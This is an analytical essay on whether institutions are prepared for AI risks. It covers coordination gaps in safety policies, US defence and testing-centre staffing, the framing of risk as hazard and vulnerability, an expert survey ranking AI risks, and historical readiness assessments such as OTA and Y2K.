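Even an institution that could act quickly may have little reason to. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) examines the policies in which leading AI companies set out which dangerous capabilities would trigger which safeguards. These policies focus on preventing disasters and include little about how companies, governments and the operators of power grids or hospitals would work together if prevention failed.

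According to Mengesha, institutions respond late because a few organisations bear the costs of preparing, while everyone shares the benefits. Suppose ten companies could each spend $10 million on emergency planning, and each plan would cut every company's expected losses by $3 million. A company that planned alone would spend $10 million to save itself $3 million, so no company plans alone. If all ten planned, each would spend $10 million and save $30 million. But a company would do better still if only the other nine planned, because it would save $27 million and spend nothing.

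Uncertainty makes this worse. Mengesha cites an experiment by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg in which players could pay into a common fund to avoid a climate catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when the players did not know how much money would be enough. AI companies disagree about where the dangerous thresholds are, and they can't tell what their competitors would do on reaching one.

Companies also have reasons to keep their plans vague. A precise trigger limits what managers can do later and gives regulators and competitors something to use against the company. A trigger can also lose credibility by going off too easily, or let harm build up by going off too late. Somebody has to keep the indicators up to date, and without steady funding this work becomes an occasional check that gives no warning.

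Other fields have partly solved this problem by deciding in advance what terms mean and who will contact whom. In nuclear safety, the International Atomic Energy Agency and its partners rate accidents on a common scale, so officials in different countries do not have to argue about terms during an emergency. In public health, the International Health Regulations require governments to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be an international emergency. The US government names a lead agency for each infrastructure sector, such as energy or water, and that agency brings the operators together before anything goes wrong.

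For AI, Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would publish descriptions of possible crises, such as a cyberattack that disables safety systems in a biology laboratory. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans. If a hospital network was counting on a cloud provider to shut down a model, and the provider's plan did not mention this, both would learn of the mismatch before a crisis.

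The registry has its own incentive problem. An honest plan reveals a company's weaknesses and mainly helps others, so companies might file impressive plans that they cannot carry out. Mengesha acknowledges this risk and suggests rewards, such as access to public computing power or government contracts, and deposits that companies would lose if they failed to act as promised. Mengesha also argues for starting with an imperfect system rather than waiting for a perfect one, and says that willing countries or companies could begin without a global agreement. The health regulations only partly support this argument, because they gave governments a common procedure but many countries never built the required capacity.

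### The Pentagon's responsible-AI office

The US Department of Defense fell behind even though it had a plan and an office to carry it out. In 2022 it published a list of 64 efforts to make its use of AI safe and lawful. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed the progress of these efforts in *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026.

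Military Times reports that 29 of the 64 efforts were still incomplete in April 2026, and that the division in charge of responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February. Its officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. A council meant to help the armed services solve common problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, because the staff who organised it were busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. During that time, officials in four parts of the department had difficulties that more collaboration could have eased.

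Reorganisation is a recurring problem. According to GAO, the US Department of Defense closed its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2022 and gave the work to a new chief digital and AI officer, who reported to the deputy secretary. In August 2025 it moved that officer down a level, under the head of research and engineering.

GAO also questioned officials responsible for ten AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. Ten projects are a small sample of the department's 378 uses of AI in February 2026, and some were at an early stage.

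These findings measure effort better than safety. A count of unfinished tasks gives a minor training document the same weight as a testing standard, and GAO does not show that the vacancies led to an accident. The plan also leaves most of the work to the armed services and defence agencies rather than the division.

General staff cuts explain only part of the vacancies, and priorities probably mattered more. The department's civilian workforce shrank by about 10.7 per cent between December 2024 and January 2026, according to DefenseScoop, but 70 per cent of the division's posts were empty. Under a strategy of January 2026, the department had to speed up its adoption of AI, while the principles of responsible AI came in a memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, told KJZZ that the memo was not a formal instruction. An institution can therefore look unable to respond when its leaders have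 chosen to do something else first. More money would help an institution that is unable to respond, but it might change nothing where leaders have other priorities.

### The American and British testing centres

The US government also has a small centre in the Department of Commerce that tests advanced AI models. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, has been renamed twice, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, although most of the leading AI companies are American. It had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research.

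In April the US government hired a director for its AI safety centre and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of the centre's parent institute has since run both.

Britain's AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff. The British and American budgets cover somewhat different work, since the British institute also funds outside researchers, and a large budget does not guarantee that companies will change a model after a bad test result. But the American centre's silence directly affects whether other institutions notice a danger. If its staff find a dangerous capability and tell only the White House, a state regulator or a bank has to discover it for itself.

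The White House has been taking closer control of the centre. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics fear that political appointees could soften or hide its findings. Supporters think being closer to the president could bring it attention and money. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports a White House official's explanation that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor. If coordination was poor, the move could speed up decisions but still leave the public with less warning.

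### When institutions act quickly

Institutions sometimes respond quickly. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received phone calls in a cloned version of President Biden's voice that urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Eighteen days later, the Federal Communications Commission announced that a 1991 law on automated calls already covered AI voices. It had begun studying the question the previous November and did not need a new law. Enforcement took until September, when the commission fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million under a different law against falsifying caller numbers.

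American bank regulators moved even faster in March 2023. Silicon Valley Bank failed on a Friday, and by Sunday evening the government had guaranteed all its deposits. Officials used a legal power Congress had created in 1991 and had an insurance fund to pay with. But the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had seen weaknesses at the bank before it failed and had not forced it to fix them in time.

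The response to COVID-19 shows how much time overlapping steps can save. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain authorised a vaccine that December. Researchers had already worked on the underlying technology for years, but governments also saved time by paying for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and regulators by reviewing trial data as it arrived. The fraud office could similarly start building a safeguard while its managers were still deciding which one to use. That would save up to five months, but it would waste money if they chose a different one.

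Some decisions on AI in 2026 were also quick, though they required less of governments. The AI Omnibus, which mainly postponed work, became law eight months after the Commission proposed it in November 2025, compared with 40 months for the original Act. It had a narrow purpose and a hard deadline. Garrigues notes that it was published "at the very last minute", nine days before the original duties were due to begin.

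In the United States, six technology companies signed a safety accord with President Trump at the end of September 2026. They promised to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and they want an independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Four months is fast for a new system of oversight, and that speed is possible partly because the accord leaves out enforcement. The accord is voluntary, and as of November the government had not said how it would check compliance.

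The fast responses that worked had legal powers, money or technical knowledge ready beforehand. A government can create these before it knows which threat will arrive. The examples are all well-known successes, though, and rushed failures might have had the same things ready.

### When waiting prevents a bad rule

Delay can also improve a rule. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no specific duties for developers of general-purpose models. The law was still unfinished when ChatGPT appeared, so legislators could add them. If the EU had passed the Act sooner, it would have needed to amend it almost at once.

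Early rules can also outlast the reasons for them. In 1865 the British Parliament limited steam-powered road vehicles to four miles an hour and required someone to walk ahead of them with a red flag. The rules were meant for heavy engines that frightened horses and damaged roads. Parliament later relaxed the flag rule but kept the speed limit until 1896, when the first light motor cars had already arrived. Rules, like technologies, become hard to change, which is the other half of the Collingridge dilemma.

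Waiting to regulate is worthwhile if what people learn prevents more harm than the unregulated technology does in the meantime. Suppose that a bad rule would do 100 units of harm, and that the chance of writing one is 30 per cent today and 10 per cent after a year of study. Waiting a year then prevents 20 units of harm on average. If the technology does 1 unit of harm a month, it does 12 units in that year, so waiting is better. At 3 units a month it does 36, so acting now is better. The case for waiting is weaker when a rule is easy to repeal. If a bad rule would do only 30 units of harm before it was corrected, waiting would prevent just 6 units, and acting now would be better even at 1 unit a month.

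The argument for waiting holds only if somebody uses the time to learn. It is a reasonable defence of the long negotiations over general-purpose models, but not of the Pentagon's council, which went for months without meeting. Repeated postponement may also discourage companies from preparing on time. Those that prepared for the EU's original deadline spent money that their competitors could put off, so some will probably wait next time.

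### Using AI to speed up institutions

If AI makes claimants and criminals faster, it might also make officials faster. Fortune (2026) reports a claim by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, that AI can draft a report to Congress in five hours that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. That is 40 times faster, but Michael is estimating the benefit of a policy he supports, and his figure doesn't measure the quality of the reports.

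Even if the estimate is right, drafting is only part of a response. Suppose the fraud office spends three of its 18 months reading and writing. Doing that work 40 times faster cuts the total to about 15 months, so the office is eight months late instead of 11. Negotiating with suppliers, training staff and waiting for test results still take as long as before. Faster drafting can also move work to the people who have to read the results. Congress, for example, required about 1,400 reports from the department in 2020, up from 500 in 2000.

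AI could save more time at the noticing step, where the delay often lasts years. Software that compared each month's tribunal claims with those of earlier years could show, before the backlog grew, that claims were getting longer. AI could also help in computer security, where Bernardi and colleagues, like Toner, want defenders to use the most advanced models first.

However, institutions first have to get the tools, and the same slow procedures apply. GAO studied 13 AI purchases by four federal agencies. Biometric Update reports that the obstacles included a shortage of experts and the time traditional purchasing takes. The Federal Emergency Management Agency bought a system that analyses geographical data but did not secure the necessary rights in the contract, so its officials could not share some of the results with federal and state partners.

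## Whether the gap is a separate risk

Late responses make many harms worse, but this does not show that unpreparedness is a separate risk. The distinction matters to anyone who keeps a list of risks, because each entry usually gets an owner and a budget. If unpreparedness is a separate risk, it needs its own entry. If it is a weakness that makes other risks worse, it belongs in the assessment of each of those risks, and if it is only a loose label, it should be left out.

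### Three positions

The argument for treating unpreparedness as a separate risk is that AI can overload institutions even when it works properly and nobody misuses it. For example, people using a reliable chatbot to write honest claims can file so many that a tribunal cannot decide cases on time. A list of risks that covered only attacks and malfunctions would omit this harm, and nobody would be responsible for preventing it.

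Others would call unpreparedness a *vulnerability*, a weakness that does damage only when something else happens. A hospital without a backup generator comes to no harm until the power fails. This view explains why the same power cut can do much more damage to one hospital than to another. It also explains why one improvement, such as a generator, can reduce the damage from storms, cyberattacks and equipment faults.

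Sceptics can answer that "unpreparedness" is a vague name for harms that should be listed separately. Slow tribunals, voice-cloning fraud and doctors' lost skills have different causes and remedies, so telling a minister that the country is unprepared gives little guidance on what to do. The label is also easy to apply after any harm, because someone will have failed to prevent it. Such broad labels are hard to catalogue. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) database of 1,725 risks from 74 documents, treats "damage to political and economic institutions" as too broad to classify. It also excludes an entry called "Governance - Regulation" because the source did not explain how regulation was a risk.

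### Misuse, accident and structure

Analysts used to sort most AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse means that a person uses AI unethically, for example to fake a voice for a fraud. An accident means that a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, 2019) argued that this division misses a great deal because it looks only at the last step before the harm. The paper proposed adding a *structural* perspective, which examines how a technology changes people's situation and incentives.

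Their example is the European railway system before the First World War. Train schedules depended on one another, so a country had to mobilise its whole army quickly or not at all. On one interpretation, this pushed governments into a large war even though many of them had defensive motives. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. The trains ran as their builders intended and nobody misused them, so any harm they contributed to was neither misuse nor an accident.

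One way to recognise a structural risk is to ask whether the danger would change if one person had acted differently. Stopping a criminal may prevent a fraud, and a more careful engineer may prevent a crash, but a structural risk stays about the same because someone else in the same position would probably do the same thing. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking who set it off.

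They describe how AI and the structure around it affect each other. AI can change the structure, for instance by helping a state track its rival's missiles and submarines. The rival might then fear losing its ability to retaliate, and so strike early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. The structure can also cause accidents with AI. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian whom its sensors had detected early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they worried that an oversensitive car would look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting their unit.

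The overloaded tribunal only partly fits the idea of structural risk. The queue would hardly change if one worker decided not to file, which makes the problem look structural. But a single government could shorten the queue considerably by paying for more tribunal members. Structural risk also comes from incentives, while unpreparedness is often a shortage of staff, money or legal power. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that regulators' lack of resources and competence tends to be the biggest obstacle to fixing structural problems within a country. In their account, unpreparedness mostly stops people from dealing with a risk that has some other cause.

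*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with the policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, warns against treating structural risk as a fixed category. Incentives contribute to accidents and misuse too, as the Uber crash shows, so it makes little sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. A better question is how much incentives contributed to a particular risk. A later comment by the same writer called the three-way division a confusing abstraction, since most failures mix bad intentions, incompetence and bad incentives. The same advice applies to unpreparedness. The share of AI risk due to unpreparedness has no clear meaning, but investigators can estimate how much worse a particular fraud became because a bank was slow.

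### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster researchers have long separated a dangerous event from the conditions that turn it into a disaster. The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) defines *disaster risk* as potential loss that depends on hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity. The hazard is the dangerous event, such as a flood. According to PreventionWeb (2015), exposure is the people, buildings and other assets that the hazard can reach, and vulnerability is how easily they suffer damage. Capacity is what people can do to protect themselves, such as pumping out water or moving residents to higher ground.

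A common shorthand leaves out capacity, or counts it as part of vulnerability, and multiplies the rest:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Multiplying the factors is a simplification, because UNDRR does not specify how they combine. But it captures the idea that a flood in an empty valley is not a disaster, and neither is a badly built house where floods never come.

In the voice-cloning case, the hazard is criminals with cloning software. The exposure is the customers who can move money by telephone, and the vulnerability is how often a cloned voice gets past the bank's checks. A bank can reduce exposure by no longer accepting instructions by telephone, or reduce vulnerability by calling customers back on a known number, but neither measure affects the software.

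*Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2018) applied these terms to existential risk. Researchers in that field had concentrated on hazards that could wipe out humanity directly, such as a supervolcano, a nuclear war or a misaligned AI. Liu and colleagues argue that focusing on events that would kill everyone at once is unhelpfully narrow, because weaknesses in human societies also help determine whether an event becomes a catastrophe. Proponents of the accumulative view of AI risk later made a similar argument. UNDRR also took up the approach in a 2023 report by Stauffer and colleagues, which the newsletter article *What could go wrong?* describes as covering hazards that could escalate into global catastrophes when they meet matching vulnerabilities and exposures.

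This work supports calling unpreparedness a vulnerability, but it gives no reason to treat unpreparedness as less important than the hazards. If risk is the product of these factors, halving vulnerability reduces risk as much as halving the hazard.

### An attack and an overload in numbers

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of an attack that would cause 100 units of damage. The expected loss is 10. If preparation cuts the damage to 40, the expected loss falls to 4, a reduction of 6. If the attack becomes twice as likely, the expected loss is 20 without preparation and 8 with it, a reduction of 12. If the attack becomes impossible, preparation makes no difference. In this example, unpreparedness multiplies the expected loss from an attack but is not a separate source of risk.

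Now suppose there is also an office that can handle 100 cases in a given period. Ordinary use of chatbots raises the number of cases from 80 to 120, and each case the office cannot handle adds 0.2 to the loss. The office cannot handle 20 cases, so the loss is 4. If the office had prepared by raising its capacity to 120, there would be no loss.

| | Unprepared | Prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from the attack | 10 | 4 |
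| Loss from the overload | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 4 |
| Total if attacks are impossible | 4 | 0 |

The best argument for a separate risk is that the unprepared society still loses 4 when nobody attacks and nothing malfunctions. This shows that preparation can matter even without an attack or a malfunction. But the overload also required a surge in demand from outside the office. If chatbots had raised the number of cases only to 95, the office could have handled them all. Disaster researchers call floods hazards even though nobody intends them. If a surge caused by ordinary use also counts as a hazard, the office's lack of capacity is a vulnerability like any other, rather than a separate risk.

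### How two reference works classify it

Slattery and colleagues sort the MIT repository's risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The subdomain closest to the preparedness gap is "governance failure", in which regulation and oversight fail to keep pace with AI, so people cannot manage its risks properly. It is narrower than the gap because it covers missing or weak rules but not, for example, a tribunal that has adequate rules and too few members.

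The entry also does not quite fit the repository's own definition of a risk. Slattery and colleagues, following the Society for Risk Analysis, define an AI risk as the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence associated with developing or deploying AI. A court ceasing to function would be such an occurrence, but a missing rule is a condition that does harm by letting occurrences happen or get worse. The governance failure that the entry describes is therefore closer to a vulnerability than to a risk.

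The International AI Safety Report 2026 takes the other approach. It sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs, and covers resilience as part of managing risk. Safeguards on AI systems will sometimes fail, so the report recommends several layers of defence, including resilience. If three layers each stop 80 per cent of the attacks that reach them, 8 in every 1,000 attacks get through, and resilience limits the damage they do.

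Describing defences as layers works well for attacks but less well for overload, because the earlier layers have nothing to stop. Filters, safety tests and monitoring should all allow a chatbot to help a worker write a truthful claim. The institution that receives these claims has to deal with all of them, so its preparedness is the only defence against overload.

### Whether reliable AI and honest users can still cause the harm

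Four tests help decide among the three positions. The first is whether the harm can occur when AI works reliably and nobody has bad intentions. If it can't, unpreparedness only increases the losses from misuse and accidents.

Overload passes this test in principle, but real cases are mixed. Some of the extra work at the Fair Work Commission comes from chatbots inventing facts, which is a malfunction. The missing jobs for young workers would be a clearer case, because employers who hire fewer beginners are using AI as its makers intended, but economists disagree about whether AI is the cause. A secure system can also do harm in the wrong role. Andrew Gamino-Cheong, co-founder of an AI governance company, told TechTarget that a perfectly secure model may still be the wrong tool for choosing whom to hire.

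"No ill intent" can also cover different degrees of fault. A comment under the forum post on structural risk lists the grades lawyers use: intent, a known side effect, recklessness, negligence and pure accident. A government that ignored clear warnings about machine-written filings might be negligent even though it wished nobody harm. In the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah observes that people still blame Boeing for its 737 MAX "accidents", while "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Calling every late response structural could therefore excuse institutions that had the warning, the money and the power to act.

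### Whether it needs different remedies

Zwetsloot and Dafoe connect concern about misuse with restrictions on dangerous technology and punishment for offenders, and concern about accidents with efforts to make systems more reliable and understandable. None of these policies would shorten the tribunal's queue of honest claims, which would take more staff, simpler procedures or a better way to sort cases.

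But a different remedy does not prove that the risk is different. Sprinklers and laws against arson both reduce the risk of fire. Banks that call customers back to guard against voice cloning are adapting to AI, but the harm they prevent is misuse. This test shows only that someone needs to be responsible for measures outside AI development, which is true whether unpreparedness is a risk or a vulnerability.

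Listing harms only one by one can undervalue measures that reduce several of them. Suppose a reserve of trained officials costs 5 and would reduce the expected loss from each of four different harms by 2. Anyone who assesses the harms separately will reject the reserve each time, because it costs more than it saves. But the total saving is 8, so the reserve is worth buying. The same reasoning applies to spare computing equipment or a shared system for reporting incidents. Such measures also help against harms that nobody has listed, though that benefit is hard to value.

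### Whether anyone can measure it apart from capability

Preparedness can be partly measured without reference to AI. Even before chatbots existed, a court could count the cases it cleared each day. Engineers do something similar when they test a model building on a shaking table to learn how much damage each strength of earthquake would cause. They can do this without knowing how likely an earthquake is.

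The gap cannot be separated in this way, because AI affects the demand on institutions. If a better chatbot doubles the number of claims, the gap grows even though the tribunal has not changed. The argument that AI will take decades to spread therefore counts against large estimates of the gap, but it does not show that institutions are less vulnerable than they look.

AI can also affect capacity, since polished AI-written claims slow staff down and tools that summarise documents may speed them up. Disaster research has a similar difficulty. PreventionWeb points out that urbanisation and environmental damage now shape hazards, which makes it harder to separate their natural and human causes. Measuring a tribunal's capacity in staff hours would reduce the problem, since the number of hours available doesn't depend on who or what wrote the claims.

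### Whether listing it counts the same harm twice

In the worked example, the unprepared society has an expected loss of 14, with 10 from the attack and 4 from the overload. Preparation would prevent 10 of the 14. If an analyst adds "unpreparedness" as a third risk with an expected loss of 10, the total rises to 24, although the society's expected loss is still 14. The analyst has counted the avoidable part of the attack loss and all of the overload loss twice.

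Double counting does little harm in a catalogue. A catalogue is meant to keep people from overlooking risks, so an extra entry is better than a missing one. Slattery and colleagues say that their domains overlap and that their repository does not record how likely or severe the risks are, or how they interact. Double counting becomes a problem when someone assigns numbers to the entries and adds or ranks them.

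The tests support a compromise in which unpreparedness is treated as a vulnerability. An assessor can record it next to each risk as the extra loss that would occur without preparation. Overload from ordinary use should have its own entry, because lists built around misuse and malfunction leave it out. The sceptics are right that "unpreparedness" is too vague to be an entry, but if people examined the harms only one at a time, as the sceptics conclude they should, nobody would pay for measures that help against several at once.

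### Whether it is the greatest risk

Some people go further and call society's unpreparedness the greatest danger from AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the largest relevant comparison, applied the Delphi method to the MIT repository's 24 subdomains. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous answers and reasons.

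The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025, with 214 experts completing every round. Each expert rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. "Business as usual" assumed no additional measures against AI risks, and "pragmatic mitigations" assumed that governments and organisations made cost-effective efforts.

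The study classed harm as catastrophic if it caused more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or an outcome treated as comparable, such as a global collapse of democracy. These thresholds are not equivalent. One participant pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would reach $100 billion, even if society as a whole became better off.

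Experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more for 18 of the 24 risks under business as usual. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, together with governance failure:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
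| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| Governance failure | 3.44 or lower | about 14% | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems. Some of the figures for governance failure are inferences. Saeri and colleagues give a range of 14 to 17 per cent for governance failure and competitive dynamics, with competitive dynamics at the upper end. With mitigations, every risk stays above 5 per cent and five stay above 10 per cent. Governance failure is not one of those five, so it falls between 5 and 10 per cent. Environmental harm and inequality are among the five, although neither is in the top five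 under business as usual.

Governance failure is therefore not the greatest risk by either measure. It was also not among the five most common answers when all the experts chose up to three risks that concerned them most. The most common answer was weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8 per cent of experts chose.

The ranking also does not show clearly which risk is greatest. Three risks tie for first place on average severity, and the top five are within 0.05 points of each other on a five-point scale. Nor does the average show how likely the worst outcomes are. An expert who puts 80 points on level 3 and 20 on level 4 gives an average of 3.2 and no chance of catastrophe. Another who puts 10, 20, 30, 20 and 20 points on levels 1 to 5 also gives an average of 3.2, but with a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the chance of catastrophe overlap as well,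 at 16.9 to 26.4 per cent for dangerous capabilities and 12.0 to 21.6 per cent for competitive dynamics.

The risks overlap too, although the study's supplement says the repository's categories were meant to be mutually exclusive. If 18 risks each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 per cent if the risks were independent, but 10 per cent if they all described the same event. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined chance and warn readers not to infer a high one. One participant, who gave governance failure a 40 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, called it "a direct cause of other harms", especially racing and unsafe deployment. An expert who thinks this way may count the same disaster under governance failure, competitive dynamics and weapons.

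The study's figures for other risks may also include part of the effect of unpreparedness. The chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities falls by about 10 percentage points between the two scenarios, and the chance from weapons and cyberattacks by 9. Some of that improvement would come from better-prepared institutions and some from safer AI systems. The study cannot separate the two effects, because it described the mitigations in one sentence and left the experts to imagine the details. The low rank of governance failure is therefore only weak evidence that unpreparedness matters less than weapons or dangerous capabilities.

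The probabilities themselves may also be unreliable. Saeri and colleagues describe them as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, but for much larger catastrophes, with thresholds such as 800 million deaths. Good forecasters have also made large errors about AI, for example in predicting its progress in mathematics. The panels differed in size, with 155 experts claiming expertise in governance failure and only 34 in environmental harm. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that experts may find it easier to imagine a catastrophic attack than a gradual social change, which would lower the ranking of slow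 harms.

A more useful survey would cover one harm at a time, such as a cyberattack on a power grid. Experts would estimate the expected damage twice, once for a well-prepared grid operator and once for an unprepared one, assuming the same AI systems and safeguards in both cases. The difference would be an estimate of how much preparedness affects that risk. It would still be an opinion, but researchers could compare it with the damage from real attacks on both kinds of operator.

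## How readiness was assessed for earlier technologies

A weakness is usually cheaper to fix before it does damage, so governments have long tried to judge whether they are ready for a new technology or a known danger. Four of their methods have records long enough to check: written assessments of a technology, scales of readiness, the count of repaired computer systems before the year 2000, and the yearly estimate of what countries need in order to adapt to climate change.

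### Technology assessment

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to advise it on what new technologies might do. When a congressional committee asked for a study, OTA's director put a proposal to the Technology Assessment Board, which had six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties. If the board agreed, OTA's staff chose an advisory panel of outsiders. According to OTA's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, the staff then gathered evidence from surveys, site visits, workshops and contractors, and wrote a draft. Staff and outside experts reviewed the draft, and the board saw the final version before release.

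Nearly 5,000 outsiders a year took part in panels and workshops for the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). OTA looked for people with different views and did not ask its panels to agree, but its staff remained responsible for the conclusions. Its reports typically set out several policy options and their likely effects, and left the choice to Congress.

In 1982, when few households had a computer, OTA judged in *Implications of Electronic Mail and Message Systems for the U.S. Postal Service* that two thirds or more of the mail could in principle be sent electronically, and that the Postal Service's mail volume would probably peak within about ten years. Volume rose from about 114 billion items in 1982 to 213 billion in 2006, partly because computers also made it cheaper to send targeted advertisements, then fell back to roughly the 1982 level by 2024. OTA was right that volume would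 decline, but it predicted the peak about 14 years too early. If the Postal Service had cut its sorting capacity in 1992 because of this forecast, it could not have handled the mail that followed.

Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995, after Republicans won both houses and promised to cut spending. The encyclopedia entry *Office of Technology Assessment* argues that OTA's neutrality made it hard to defend. Because it supplied information and did not press for policies, critics could claim that the much larger Congressional Research Service would do the same job. Some members also complained that studies arrived too late to affect a vote. Others suspected bias, partly because of a 1984 paper in which the physicist Ashton Carter judged a near-perfect shield against Soviet missiles too unlikely to base policy on, though no country has built such a shield since.

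GAO, Congress's audit office, took over some of OTA's work. Sargent (2020), in *The Office of Technology Assessment*, counts 16 technology assessments by GAO between 2002 and 2019, while OTA had produced about 750 reports in 23 years. In 2019 GAO opened a new science and technology office and planned to increase its analysts from 49 to 140. In its April 2025 assessment of generative AI, GAO found it difficult to make definitive statements about the risks because the technology changes quickly and developers keep key technical information private.

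European parliaments have set up their own technology assessment offices. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology writes briefings, usually about four pages long, that make no recommendations. Their short length avoids OTA's problem of lateness but leaves little room for original research. In France, members of parliament lead the studies themselves. The Danish Board of Technology became known for conferences at which a small group of ordinary citizens questioned experts and wrote the conclusions, but it lost its public funding in 2011.

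A technology assessment can cover a danger that nobody has measured and explain how a technology would affect an institution. But it produces an argument rather than a measurement, so a parliament cannot use the assessment to tell whether it is better prepared than a year earlier.

### Technology and societal readiness levels

In the 1970s, NASA engineers began using a scale to rate how ready a new device was to fly. In 1995, John Mankins of NASA published definitions of the nine *technology readiness levels* in use today. Engineers judge from test results whether a device has reached each level.

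Innovation Fund Denmark, a public body that finances research, later published nine *societal readiness levels* modelled on NASA's scale. They describe how far a project has got in solving a social problem together with the people it affects. In simplified wording, the two scales are:

| Level | Technology readiness | Societal readiness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers observe the basic principles | The team identifies a social problem |
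| 2 | They formulate a use for them | The team proposes a solution and names the people affected |
| 3 | Experiments show that the key function works | The team first tests the solution with those people |
| 4 | Components work in a laboratory | A pilot in a realistic setting confirms the problem |
| 5 | Components work in realistic conditions | People in the field confirm the solution |
| 6 | A prototype works in realistic conditions | The team demonstrates the solution and gathers reactions |
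| 7 | A prototype works in space | The team refines the solution and retests it if necessary |
| 8 | The finished system passes its flight tests | The solution and a plan for society to adapt are complete |
| 9 | The system has flown a successful mission | The solution has worked in real use |

Nuclear power can be rated on both the technology and societal scales. The pressurised water reactor has been at technology level 9 for more than 60 years, if "flown a successful mission" means "worked in normal operation". France gets about two thirds of its electricity from such reactors, which suggests level 9 on the societal scale too. Germany also ran them for decades, but it closed its last three in April 2023 because society had changed its mind, even though the reactors still worked. The societal scale cannot record this reversal, because it is based on the assumption that a solution stays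 accepted once it has worked in real use. Neither country has opened a permanent store for its most radioactive waste, so that part of the technology would rate much lower.

A single scale of readiness levels suits a device because it has one specification, a known operating environment and tests that come in a natural order. Even so, a level is valid only for the environment in which engineers tested the device. In June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. Its guidance software had flown successfully on Ariane 4, but the new rocket gained horizontal speed faster, which produced a number too large for the software to handle.

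Groups within a society can be at different levels at the same time. Australian workers already use chatbots to file unfair dismissal claims, which might put them at societal level 9. The Fair Work Commission is still finding out whether its new AI guidance works, so it might be at level 4. The average of 6.5 describes neither group, and averaging is doubtful anyway because the levels only give an order. The step from 3 to 4 may be much harder than the step from 8 to 9.

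The ladder also leaves out volume, so a drafting tool that passed every trial could still overload a tribunal.

### The Year 2000 problem

Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. A program that calculated the age of someone born in 1935 by subtracting 35 from 00 would get minus 35. Programmers knew what the fault was and when it would cause errors, but they had to search millions of lines of code to find every instance.

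In the United States, each federal agency listed the systems it considered critical to its mission, repaired or replaced them, and reported how many were ready. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, combined the reports and published the results every quarter:

| Date | Share of critical federal systems reported ready |
|---|---|
| May 1997 | 21% |
| February 1998 | 35% |
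| December 1998 | 61% |
| February 1999 | 79% |
| March 1999 | 92% |
| June 1999 | 93% |
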